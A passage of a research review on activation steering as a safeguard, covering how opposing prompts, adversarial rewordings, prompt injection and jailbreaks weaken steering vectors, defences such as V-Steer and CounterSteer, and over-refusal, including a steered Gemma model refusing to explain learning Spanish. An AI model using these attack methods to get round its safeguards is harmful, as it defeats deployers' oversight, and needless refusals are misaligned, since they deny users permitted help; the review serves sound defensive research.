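The results for survival instinct fit the additive view almost exactly, but those for corrigibility do not fit at all, because the opposing prompt removed about four-fifths of steering's effect. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, and the log-odds of an average can differ from the average log-odds, but those problems are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Additivity therefore seems to hold for some combinations of trait and prompt but not others, and the failure here favoured the prompt.

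### Prompts push harder at some tokens than others

Longer answers also complicate this view, because a constant vector pushes equally at every token, while Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's push varies. When a prompt asked for sycophancy, its push was strongest at the ends of sentences and at branching points, where the answer could turn sycophantic or not. An opposing prompt might therefore win at the few tokens that determine the answer, even if steering pushes harder on average. This is only a possibility, because they didn't test steering against an opposing prompt.

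Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), varies the steering strength from token to token in the way a prompt does. The edit is:

h ← h + α·λ(h)·z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + k)

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and k are learned parameters that let the model's current state set the strength at each token. To train a PSR model, the researchers generate answers with a steering prompt, feed the same answers through the model without the prompt, and adjust z, w and k until the edited activations resemble the prompted ones. The table gives average scores out of 100 for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, with each method's strength set so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

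| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

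Varying the steering strength helped a lot at one layer but very little when steering covered every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of constant steering to the places where a prompt would have acted. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect of a constant vector at layer 16 had begun to resemble a prompt's effect by layer 26. This supports the additive view because it means uniform and varied steering can have similar effects.

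An attacker might be able to switch PSR's steering off with a prompt. Because h sets the steering strength, the steering stops at any token where the prompt pushes w·h + k below zero. With a constant vector, the attacker could only outweigh the steering.

### Steering that turns into text

The formula treats steering and examples as separate, which is reasonable when the answer is one word. In a longer answer, steering changes the words the model writes, and those words become part of the context that shapes what it writes next. Zhu and Zhu show this effect with prefix steering, which edits only the final prompt token and sometimes a few tokens after it. When they steered OLMo 3 7B at only the final prompt token of a request for instructions to make a synthetic opioid, the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. In another task, brief steering at the start controlled how the model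 formatted its final answer, even after a long stretch of reasoning.

Early steering can therefore add evidence in its own favor, because a refusal that has begun makes further refusal more likely. The formula leaves out this effect, which would presumably favor a hostile prompt instead if that prompt determined the first few words. Prefix steering is also particularly vulnerable to long prompts because, once it stops, the edited token can influence later ones only through attention, and other text competes for that attention. Zhu and Zhu did not test prefix steering against opposing prompts.

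They did find a case where steering and prompting differed in strength. The models seemed to put final maths answers in a box by default. Prompting worked well when the instruction was to use a box, but steering worked better when it was to use plain text. Steering also did better on harmful requests. Both results are compatible with the two effects adding up, provided the instruction contributes less than the vector when it goes against a model's default behaviour.

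### Steering together with a prompt that agrees

If the effects of steering and prompting add up, using both in the same direction should have a stronger effect than using either alone. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested this in *Beyond Multiple Choice* on summaries of news articles, chats and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They steered with difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

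On Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move average sentiment to roughly 0.5 above or below neutral, on a scale from −1 to 1. With a matching prompt, a strength of 0.5 was enough. The advantage of combining steering with a prompt shrank at higher strengths, as the formula predicts when a probability nears its maximum, although damaged text may also have contributed.

The toxicity results fit the additive view even better. Safety training had made toxic summaries very unlikely. In Llama 3.2 3B, neither a prompt nor moderate steering changed that alone, but together they strongly increased toxicity. Two influences that are each too weak to overcome a low starting point can do so together, so an effect that looks negligible when one is tested alone may matter when the other is present. A defence and a hostile prompt both act from this same starting point, so a deployer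 can't infer from a harmless result on plain prompts that much margin is left.

Combining the two reduces the quality of the text. At steering strengths above 2, the models first invented facts that suited the requested tone and then repeated the same few words. Prompting barely affected quality. Braun and colleagues recommend combining a prompt with moderate steering, which gave more control and did less damage than strong steering alone. They also found that steering controlled small models better than prompting did, but that the two were about equal in large ones. If opposing prompts also gain more from scale than steering does, users would be able to counteract steering more easily in larger models.

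Heyman and Vandeputte found similar gains on instructions about format, such as writing a certain number of sections. Adding one-layer PSR to the written instruction raised the share of instructions followed from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B, while coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. On Gemma-2-9B the share rose from 85.7% to 93.1%, and coherence hardly changed.

### Steering a model to obey the system prompt

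A deployer could also use steering to strengthen the system prompt. With one general vector for obeying the system prompt over the user, the deployer wouldn't need a separate vector for every rule. Siqi Zeng tried to build such a vector for Llama-3.1-8B in *Who is In Charge?* (October 2025) and failed.

The model Zeng steered follows social cues much more readily than system prompts. For example, it tends to follow an instruction that 90% of professionals supposedly support. Zeng computed the steering vector by taking the average activation on conflicts involving such a consensus and subtracting the average on conflicts between system and user. Zeng then asked for the capital of China, with one role (system or user) requiring fewer than five words and the other more than thirty. Stronger steering shortened the answer whichever role had asked for brevity, and in one of the two arrangements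 a random vector also shortened it.

Zeng concluded that the vector amplifies instruction-following in general, regardless of role, but the word counts are equally consistent with it just making answers shorter. Either way, it did not make the model favour the system prompt. This is probably because the model represents the two kinds of conflict along almost unrelated directions, so a vector built from one had little effect on the other. The vector that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used for the same purpose did better, though not in every set-up.

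A more successful method leaves out the vector and changes how much each instruction counts. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, call it V-Steer. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model once over the whole prompt and store each token's attention values.
2. For each attention head, estimate how much the system instruction and the conflicting user instruction each contribute to the first word of the answer.
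3. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, scale up the stored values of the system instruction and scale down those of the user's.
4. Generate the answer from the altered values.

The table shows the share of conflicts in which the model obeyed the system prompt in one version of the test. The emphatic instruction added a sentence telling the model it must always follow the constraint.

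| Model | No defence | Emphatic instruction | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6% | 10.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% | 11.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.9% | 31.7% | 92.0% |

In the additive formula, an ordinary vector changes a·m, while V-Steer in effect reduces γ, the strength of the opposing text. Reducing γ could be the better intervention. In the worked example, halving γ moves the crossover from 16 examples to 64, the same delay as steering at m = −2. If γ were reduced to zero, no number of examples would be enough.

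V-Steer requires the deployer to know which text to turn down. The tests used prompts with one instruction from each side. A simpler rule for locating those instructions mostly worked, but it cut obedience from 79.2% to 49.0% in one Llama-3.1-8B set-up. A jailbreak or a long conversation may contain no single passage that contradicts the system prompt, and turning down everything the user wrote would stop the model from answering the question. V-Steer also doesn't inherently favour system prompts. Zeng and colleagues used it just as effectively to make models favour an intern's instruction over a chief executive's.

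Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, increase the attention that every head gives to the instruction. Their theory treats the instruction and the rest of the prompt as competing sets of rules. Suppose r rules come from the instruction and k from everything else, and the boost multiplies the weight on each instruction rule by e^B. In this idealised model, opposing text has to push harder by a factor of about:

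(r·e^B + k) / (r + k)

With B = 2 and five rules on each side, the factor is about 4.2. With one instruction rule against 99 others, it is only 1.06. A boost that works well against a short contradiction could therefore do little against a very long one. Steering has the same weakness under the additive formula. Too large a boost also makes the model neglect details it needs from the user. In a small model trained on logic puzzles, Guardieiro and colleagues confirmed that an attacker had to repeat the opposing text more times when the boost was larger. Accuracy on ordinary puzzles fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

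But an attacker can also try different wording instead of adding more text. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering against instructions hidden in documents or tool results that a model reads. On one class of attack, it cut the success rate of a single attempt from 71% to 30%. An attacker who knew about the defence and tried 24 phrasings still succeeded in 13 of 18 cases. Two rival defences did worse, failing in 17 and 18 cases. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance, at least one of 24 would almost always succeed, so the five cases where the defence held must have been unusually well protected. A deployer can learn little from the average shift in behaviour about how well an attacker's best prompt will work.

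### Whether steering and prompts fail on the same inputs

In the simplest additive model, a safety prompt and a steering vector should each tend to fail on inputs that start with strongly unfavourable log-odds. This gives deployers who use both some reason to doubt that each will work where the other fails.

Steering and prompting differ in which behaviours they can produce. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared them using average scores for how well answers showed a behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting, but only 51.4 on imitating public figures, against 89.1 for prompting. The paper's explanation is that steering can amplify a disposition the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge. Refusal is closer to a disposition than to knowledge, so this weakness may matter little for safety.

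The results from Heyman and Vandeputte can be used to estimate whether the written instruction and the steering fail independently on individual inputs. If they do, the share of cases in which both fail should equal the product of their separate failure rates. The table compares that product with the failure rate when the researchers used both at once.

| Model | Instruction alone fails | One-layer PSR alone fails | Product of the two | Both together fail |
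|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 27.5% | 37.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33.2% | 45.1% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 37.3% | 14.2% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.3% | 33.9% | 4.8% | 6.9% |

The match is close, which suggests that steering and the written instruction often fail on different inputs. It isn't proof, because two effects that add up can also succeed together on an input where each would fail alone, which would hide some of the overlap in their failures. The test's design also accounts for part of the difference. Five of the twelve instruction types include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector can't carry, so steering was bound to fail on many inputs that the written instruction handled easily.

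*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) documents that steering's effect also varies between inputs for other reasons, and that on some inputs it pushes behaviour the wrong way. For a deployer facing attacks, the overlap on hostile prompts matters more than the overlap on formatting requests. The combination failed on 7% to 17% of these instructions without anyone trying to make it fail.

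## The view that steering vectors are too unreliable to depend on

On this view, steering is a poor safeguard even when nobody is attacking it, because its effect varies so much between inputs. The same vector can strongly encourage a behaviour on one question, do nothing on another and discourage the behaviour on a third. The additive formula omits this variation because it gives steering the same slope, a, on every prompt. If the slope differs between prompts and is sometimes negative, a user can get around the steering by finding a prompt on which it already fails, without having to outweigh it.

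### Steerability, one input at a time

Most of this scepticism goes back to *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which tested CAA on 40 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The behaviours include political opinions, personality traits and attitudes to being shut down, and each has a large set of two-answer questions.

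A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For each question, the researchers computed the logit difference:

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

Here y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y₋ is the other one. The difference equals the log-odds of y₊ against y₋, which is the quantity the additive formula predicts. Tan and colleagues measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability, which corresponds to a. If m rises from −2 to 1 over the range, the steerability is 1. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that steering toward the behaviour makes it less likely.

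For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between inputs and some inputs were anti-steerable, including nearly half of the inputs for several behaviours. Inputs for behaviours that steered well on average tended to form one cluster around a positive slope, while inputs for those that steered badly often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. Choosing another layer did not help, because the best layer was the same for the worst behaviours as for the rest.

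### Why a good average can mislead

Suppose the slopes for some safe behaviour follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Zero lies two-thirds of a standard deviation below the mean, so about 25% of inputs have a negative slope. Steering at strength 2 would add an average of 2 to the log-odds, enough to raise the behaviour's probability from 50% to 88%. A deployer who looked only at this average might not notice that steering had made the behaviour less likely on about a quarter of inputs.

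Steering vectors are even less reliable when the prompt opposes them. Suppose the log-odds of the safe answer start at 1 on plain prompts and an opposing prompt lowers them to −3. The table gives the share of inputs on which the model then favours the safe answer.

| Steering strength | Plain prompt | Opposing prompt | Opposing prompt, if every slope were 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
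| 1 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 84% | 37% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 57% | 100% |
| 8 | 77% | 66% | 100% |

If every slope were 1.0, any strength above 3 would defeat the opposing prompt on every input. With varied slopes, steering at any strength can make the model safe on at most 75% of inputs under the opposing prompt, because stronger steering also moves the anti-steerable inputs further in the wrong direction. On plain prompts, where the model was already safe, steering only makes it less safe.

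On real inputs, the effect of steering doesn't stay linear at high strengths. According to *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths, but a strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference. Some resistant inputs therefore do respond to stronger steering. At that strength, though, the text often drifted off topic or became incoherent, so a deployer couldn't use it.

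### What a vector picks up besides the behaviour

Part of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B, and "yes" or "no", stood for the behaviour, so the vectors should not have been biased toward any label. Steering still worked better when the target answer had a particular label. It worked better toward B for willingness to accept a neutral change of goals, and toward A for one test of self-awareness. "Yes" was generally easier to steer toward than "no".

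A steerability bias changes how much a model responds to steering, so balancing the data or adjusting the final probabilities doesn't remove it. A model's ordinary habit of picking A too often only shifts the starting point, and a deployer can correct for that. The labels explained much of the variation between inputs for some behaviours but little for others, and Tan and colleagues suspect that models have other steerability biases that nobody has identified.

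A vector may therefore represent something other than the behaviour it is named after. A table in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* also suggests this. For four of the five behaviours it lists, the vector that steered most accurately was built for a different behaviour. The best vector for general self-awareness was one built for corrigibility, although it pointed partly away from the self-awareness vector.

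### Instructions that support or oppose the vector

The results so far concern variation between ordinary questions. Tan and colleagues also added instructions that supported or opposed the behaviour, which is closer to what a deployer would face. For the belief that no humans are watching, the supporting instruction was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" and the opposing instruction was the reverse. The instruction either replaced the system prompt or came before the user's question.

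They tested four combinations:

- The vector came from plain prompts, and the user's text supported the behaviour.
- The vector came from plain prompts, and the user's text opposed the behaviour.
- The vector came from prompts whose system message supported the behaviour, and the user's text opposed it.
- The vector came from prompts whose system message opposed the behaviour, and the user's text supported it.

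Behaviours that could be steered well on plain prompts could mostly be steered well with the inserted instructions too. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Average steerability was lower with the instructions, particularly for Qwen.

These correlations are less reassuring than they seem. They pool supporting and opposing instructions. They also compare only how the behaviours rank, so the correlation would still be a perfect 1 if an opposing instruction halved every slope. And a slope doesn't show whether the vector or the instruction has the stronger effect. If an opposing instruction lowers the log-odds from 0 to −4 and leaves the slope at 1, steerability is unchanged, but at strength 1.5 the behaviour's probability is about 8% instead of 82%. The slope can also shrink, as it did for corrigibility in the early test by Panickssery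 and colleagues.

Tan and colleagues looked for what makes a vector transfer badly. They compared a vector built in setting A with one built in setting B, using both in setting B:

relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

Here s is the average steerability, and a ratio of 1 means the vector from the old setting works as well as one made for the new setting. The ratio tended to be lower when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two settings, but the correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The vectors' direction changed more predictably. The more an instruction altered the model's unsteered behaviour, the less the vectors from the two settings pointed the same way (−0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen).

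The researchers see this as a problem because people usually want steering to produce something a model doesn't normally do. It is a particular problem when the prompt opposes the steering, because an effective opposing prompt changes the model's behaviour a great deal, which is when a vector built from plain prompts fits worst. A deployer could build the vector from prompts that contain opposing text, but would have to guess what attackers will write.

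### Why some behaviours steer badly

Changing the prompts used to build the vector did not remove the unreliability in one study. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven kinds of prompt for building the vector, on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The prompts combined an instruction, five worked examples and a supplied answer in different ways. Every kind produced a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. With each kind, the vector shifted the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of test questions. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

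The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Yet a behaviour that was hard to steer with one of its vectors tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from how the model represents the behaviour, and only slightly from the source text.

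Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds that the agreement was much weaker on individual questions. Vectors built from five examples even tended to work on different questions than several of the other vectors did. Combining vectors might therefore help a deployer, but Braun did not test this. Collecting more data for the same vector would probably help less, since about 150 question pairs were enough to settle its direction for most behaviours.

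Two measurements taken while building a steering vector predicted how well it would work. The first is how closely the activation differences from each pair of source texts agree in direction. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it describes them reasonably well if they point the same way, but if they don't, they largely cancel out and leave a short vector. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, while for the least steerable it was more than four times as long.

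The second is how cleanly the vector separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Braun projects both sets onto the line through their averages and computes:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

If the averages lie at 1 and −1 and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the sets hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the sets overlap heavily. Many examples without the behaviour then already lie where examples with it usually are, so moving them further along the line has no dependable effect. A higher d′ and stronger directional agreement were both associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

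Both are correlations across 36 behaviours in one model, and Braun and colleagues avoid calling them causes. They take little compute, so they are a useful warning before deployment, but they predict only which behaviours will steer badly, not which prompts will cause problems. Braun and colleagues also tested every vector on plain questions, so their findings cover only variation in how well steering works.

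### Fifty behaviours in free text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Bas and Novak (2025) used written answers instead in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also known as *What Can We Actually Steer?*). They built difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. Steering matched prompting on personality traits but fell far behind it on public figures.

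Steering also matched prompting on misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation, scoring 71.3 against 69.4. It did much worse on stock characters such as pirates, scoring 67.1 against 88.7. Results for formatting rules were erratic. Steering produced double spacing fairly easily but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

The scores for traits and misalignment make steering look better than it is, because they don't measure the quality of the answers. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, while prompted ones scored about 88. Steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance, and those from the two prompted models scored 78.6 and 82.4. Some of those trials may have used steering strengths that no deployer would choose. As strength rose, the target behaviour first increased and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

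In their misalignment experiments, Bas and Novak steered the model toward deception and other bad behaviour, but a safety team would want to steer away from such behaviour. Success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other. They also didn't use opposing prompts.

Bas and Novak disagree with Braun about whether the separation between positive and negative examples predicts steering success. Across the 50 behaviours, they found almost no correlation between the two (−0.045). The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the studies measured separation differently. Braun divides the distance between the two averages by the spread of the examples, which matters because a large gap means little if both sets are widely scattered. Bas and Novak used an average difference without that correction. They also measured how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour, not how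 much steering had changed them, so a behaviour the model shows anyway would count as a success. Still, Braun's predictors come from multiple-choice tests, so deployers shouldn't assume they work for free text.

### Rewording the question

An attacker may be able to defeat steering without openly opposing it. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, searched for small rewordings that would do this. Their three automatic attacks replaced words with synonyms, altered characters within words, or swapped in words suggested by another language model. Each attack had to keep the text close to its original meaning, as scored by an automatic measure. The attacks sought the wording that made the steered answer least likely and stopped once that answer's probability fell below 0.3.

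The attacks succeeded on most questions. With a difference-of-means vector for conscientiousness on Qwen3-14B, they worked 90% of the time, and the average probability of the steered answer fell from 0.87 to 0.21. These figures overstate how much the attacks weakened steering, because the model already gave that answer a probability of 0.81 on the original wording without steering. The attack therefore mainly had to change the answer the model already favored. The final probabilities are also similar across models and methods partly because the search stopped at 0.3.

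A second measure better isolates the effect of steering. For each question, Le and Le compared steered and unsteered runs on the same wording to see whether the vector still raised the log-odds of the intended answer. The table shows how often it did for difference-of-means vectors, first on the original questions and then on the reworded ones.

| Model | Following a religion | Conscientiousness | Self-improvement |
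|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% → 54% | 97% → 52% | 88% → 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53% → 48% | 90% → 41% | 81% → 33% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63% → 46% | 49% → 50% | 62% → 50% |

Where steering had been reliable, it worked in the intended direction only about half the time or less after rewording. The largest drop, from 74% to 10%, was for a vector based on the main direction in which the activations varied. The biggest model changed little on one trait, but only because steering that trait was no better than chance before the rewording.

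These are worst cases because the search was designed to keep the wordings on which steered answers did worst. That is appropriate for a security test, but an ordinary typo would probably do less harm. The search also used the model's exact probabilities, which a user of a hosted service may not see. And an automatic check on meaning can miss a single word that reverses a yes-or-no question, and then the model would be right to change its answer.

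The experiment shows that an attacker can exploit the variation Tan and colleagues found, but the attack contained no counter-instruction, role-play or argument, so it doesn't measure how steering fares against those. When Le and Le rebuilt the vectors from reworded questions, two of the four methods recovered part of their effect on the medium and large models. The best layer also often changed, and an automatic method for choosing layers usually failed to find the new one.

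### How much the sceptics' evidence proves

Defenders of steering can object that a choice between A and B is an artificial test. Biases toward answer letters can't affect a model writing ordinary prose, so some of the measured unreliability should disappear in real use. Tan and colleagues reply that earlier work found multiple-choice results broadly in line with written answers. Bas and Novak's results support the sceptics on differences between behaviours, but they are averages and don't show how many individual answers moved the wrong way. The share of anti-steerable inputs in free text could therefore be well below a third.

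Model size is a weaker objection. Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but Tan and colleagues also compared average steerability in Llama 3.1 70B and three smaller models. The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in all four. Because the comparison used averages, larger models could still have fewer anti-steerable inputs.

The most serious objection to this view is that the sceptics mostly tested simple vectors. Braun suspects that adding one fixed vector is too crude for behaviours that a model represents in a more complicated way, so better methods could work better. Trained vectors such as RePS, when applied at a suitable layer, held up better than written prompts against instructions that directly opposed them. But their scores are also averages, which can hide a minority of inputs on which the vector has the opposite effect. Training doesn't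 guarantee robustness either, since one of the methods Le and Le attacked learns to adapt its steering to each input and was no more robust than the others.

The reliability of steering vectors also has to be compared with that of written instructions, which fail on some inputs too and can backfire. Braun and colleagues found that vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs, so a vector can't be treated as a guarantee. But they didn't make the same count for instructions, so their figure doesn't show that a safety prompt would do better.

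Finally, the behaviours in these tests are mostly opinions, traits and descriptions of the model itself. Refusing harmful requests may be an easier case, since safety training teaches it directly and Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls it in many open-weight models. According to Braun, steering is reliable for behaviours that have one coherent direction. Reliability in deployment would then depend largely on whether harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks still produce activations like those the vector was built from.

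## Whether refusal steering stops jailbreaks

A jailbreak changes a model's activations, so a vector that pushes toward refusal has to act on activations unlike those it was built from. If steering works because users can't change the vector, this should matter little. If the effects of steering and prompts add together, a stronger push should offset the jailbreak. If steering vectors are unreliable, one built from plainly worded requests may have no effect on disguised ones. Most of the evidence fits the additive view, but a fixed push strong enough to stop the hardest jailbreaks also makes the model refuse many harmless requests.

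### The refusal direction

The case for refusal steering goes back to Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a single refusal direction in all 13 of the open-weight chat models they studied, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that the same work showed this direction is suppressed by one family of jailbreaks, which append a string of mostly meaningless text optimised by an algorithm. The obvious defence is to add the refusal direction back.

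Later work by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions together fail to capture refusal outside the usual safety cases. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* suggests that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A jailbreak could therefore hide the harm, block the refusal, or do both to some degree.

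In April 2026, *What Drives Representation Steering?* traced how a refusal vector produces its effect. About 8% to 11% of the connections between model components, counting from the steered layer onward, were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Vectors from difference of means and from two training methods pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but worked through largely the same connections, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more. Setting 85% to 96% of each vector's entries to zero preserved most of its effect.

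This suggests that a better-trained refusal vector still depends on the same mechanisms as a simple one. A jailbreak that disrupted those mechanisms might weaken both. The study used plain harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether jailbreaks do this.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) describes an experiment on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers steered them toward complying with 100 harmful requests the models had refused. The steering was less effective when the researchers kept the original reasoning than when they let the model rewrite it. Reasoning that already leans toward helping might similarly make steering toward refusal less effective.

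There is a little direct evidence on whether refusal steering stops jailbreaks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports adding a direction derived from a trained defence to reasoning models' activations while they processed jailbreaks. This steering raised refusal only partly, to 53% in GPT-OSS. The results for harmless requests on that model failed a manual check, so the effect of steering on those requests is unclear.

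### Why a fixed push causes over-refusal

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along the refusal direction exceeds 5. All the numbers here are invented.

| Request | No steering | Push of 2.5 | Push of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 3, answered | 5.5, refused | 7, refused |
| Harmful, with a stronger jailbreak | 1.5, answered | 4, answered | 5.5, refused |
| Harmless but alarming, such as how to kill a computer process | 2, answered | 4.5, answered | 6, refused |

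A push of 2.5 stops the weaker jailbreak, and the model still answers the harmless request. Stopping the stronger jailbreak takes a push of more than 3.5, but any push above 3 makes the model refuse the harmless request, so no fixed strength works for all three requests. The same problem arises whenever a jailbreak moves a harmful request further from refusal than some harmless request already is.

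Real jailbreaks often lie further from refusal than harmless requests do. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured where seven kinds of jailbreak fall along the refusal direction in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The steering strength needed to restore refusal rose almost linearly with the distance from refusal, as the additive view predicts. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests from three test sets averaged between −41 and −51, where lower means further from refusal. Six of the seven jailbreaks averaged between −64 and −75. The seventh, the optimised-text attack, averaged −26, which is closer to refusal than the harmless requests.

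These are averages over prompts that the model answered, so individual jailbreaks and harmless requests will overlap. But they imply that steering every prompt by the same amount along this one direction would make the model refuse typical harmless requests before it refused most typical jailbreaks.

Steering toward refusal causes more over-refusal in some models than in others. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions to acceptable requests increased refusals most in Llama, less in Qwen and least in Gemma. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Gemma-2-9B still refused 8 of 50 harmless requests after researchers raised 250 of its internal features linked to refusing harmful content. It declined to explain how to learn Spanish because learning a language is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Raising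 random features by the same amount did not have this effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for unrelated traits can also interfere with refusal.

### Subtracting what the jailbreak adds

A deployer can also try to remove the change that a jailbreak makes to the model's activations, instead of adding refusal. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They ran 282 harmful requests with and without a given jailbreak and recorded the activations at the last token of the instruction. The average difference is a jailbreak vector. They then subtracted this vector at every token, at one middle layer, while the model processed other jailbreaks that had previously worked.

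The jailbreaks included role-play, requests for poems, distracting extra tasks and optimised meaningless text. A steering vector derived from one kind of jailbreak usually stopped the other kinds too. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded after steering, from a starting rate of 100%, averaged over the vectors for each model. The last two columns give the results for vectors with their harmfulness component removed and for a random vector of equal length.

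| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

On the first four models, even the worst vector left attack success below 14%. The Llama results rest on only 37 to 50 examples per model, because few jailbreaks worked on the Llama models before steering. Random vectors also stopped some attacks, sometimes by adding so much noise that the answer no longer addressed the question. The jailbreak vectors usually produced a direct refusal.

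This transfer between attacks is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the unreliability view. If every jailbreak changed activations differently, a deployer would need a new vector for each one, and a vector derived from readable role-play prompts would not work against prompts made of meaningless text.

Ball and colleagues think the common factor is that jailbreaks weaken the model's representation of a request as harmful. They built a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions with similar wording. In Vicuna 13B, every jailbreak they examined made the activations at the end of the request less similar to this direction, and most of the other models showed the same pattern. Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors made them much less effective in every model except MPT.

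Reduced apparent harmfulness can't be the whole explanation for why jailbreaks work. Distracting tasks and poems reduced it most but did not succeed most often, and one role-play attack worked about 96% of the time on Qwen with a comparatively small reduction. Perhaps the model still represents the request as harmful in such cases but follows the instruction anyway.

Steering lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models, and 16 in Qwen, where the defence looked nearly perfect. Some over-refusal is also likely, though MMLU doesn't measure it, because adding the harmfulness direction made the models refuse harmless questions and subtracting a jailbreak vector has partly the same effect. The main tests used one strength and one middle layer per model, so a deployer who tuned both might lose less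 accuracy, although vectors at early and late layers stopped far fewer jailbreaks in Qwen. The researchers left out multi-turn attacks, and they expect that attacks with many examples could work through a different process.

### Instructions that have nothing to do with harm

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request makes models of several types and sizes refuse less often. A user who asks for a particular format might therefore weaken a safeguard by accident.

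The researchers tried to restore refusal in Qwen3-1.7B by steering. A vector built from prompts without the instructions was not enough, but vectors related to the instructions restored refusal even though they were unrelated to it. The researchers also found signs that the instructions change which directions matter for refusal.

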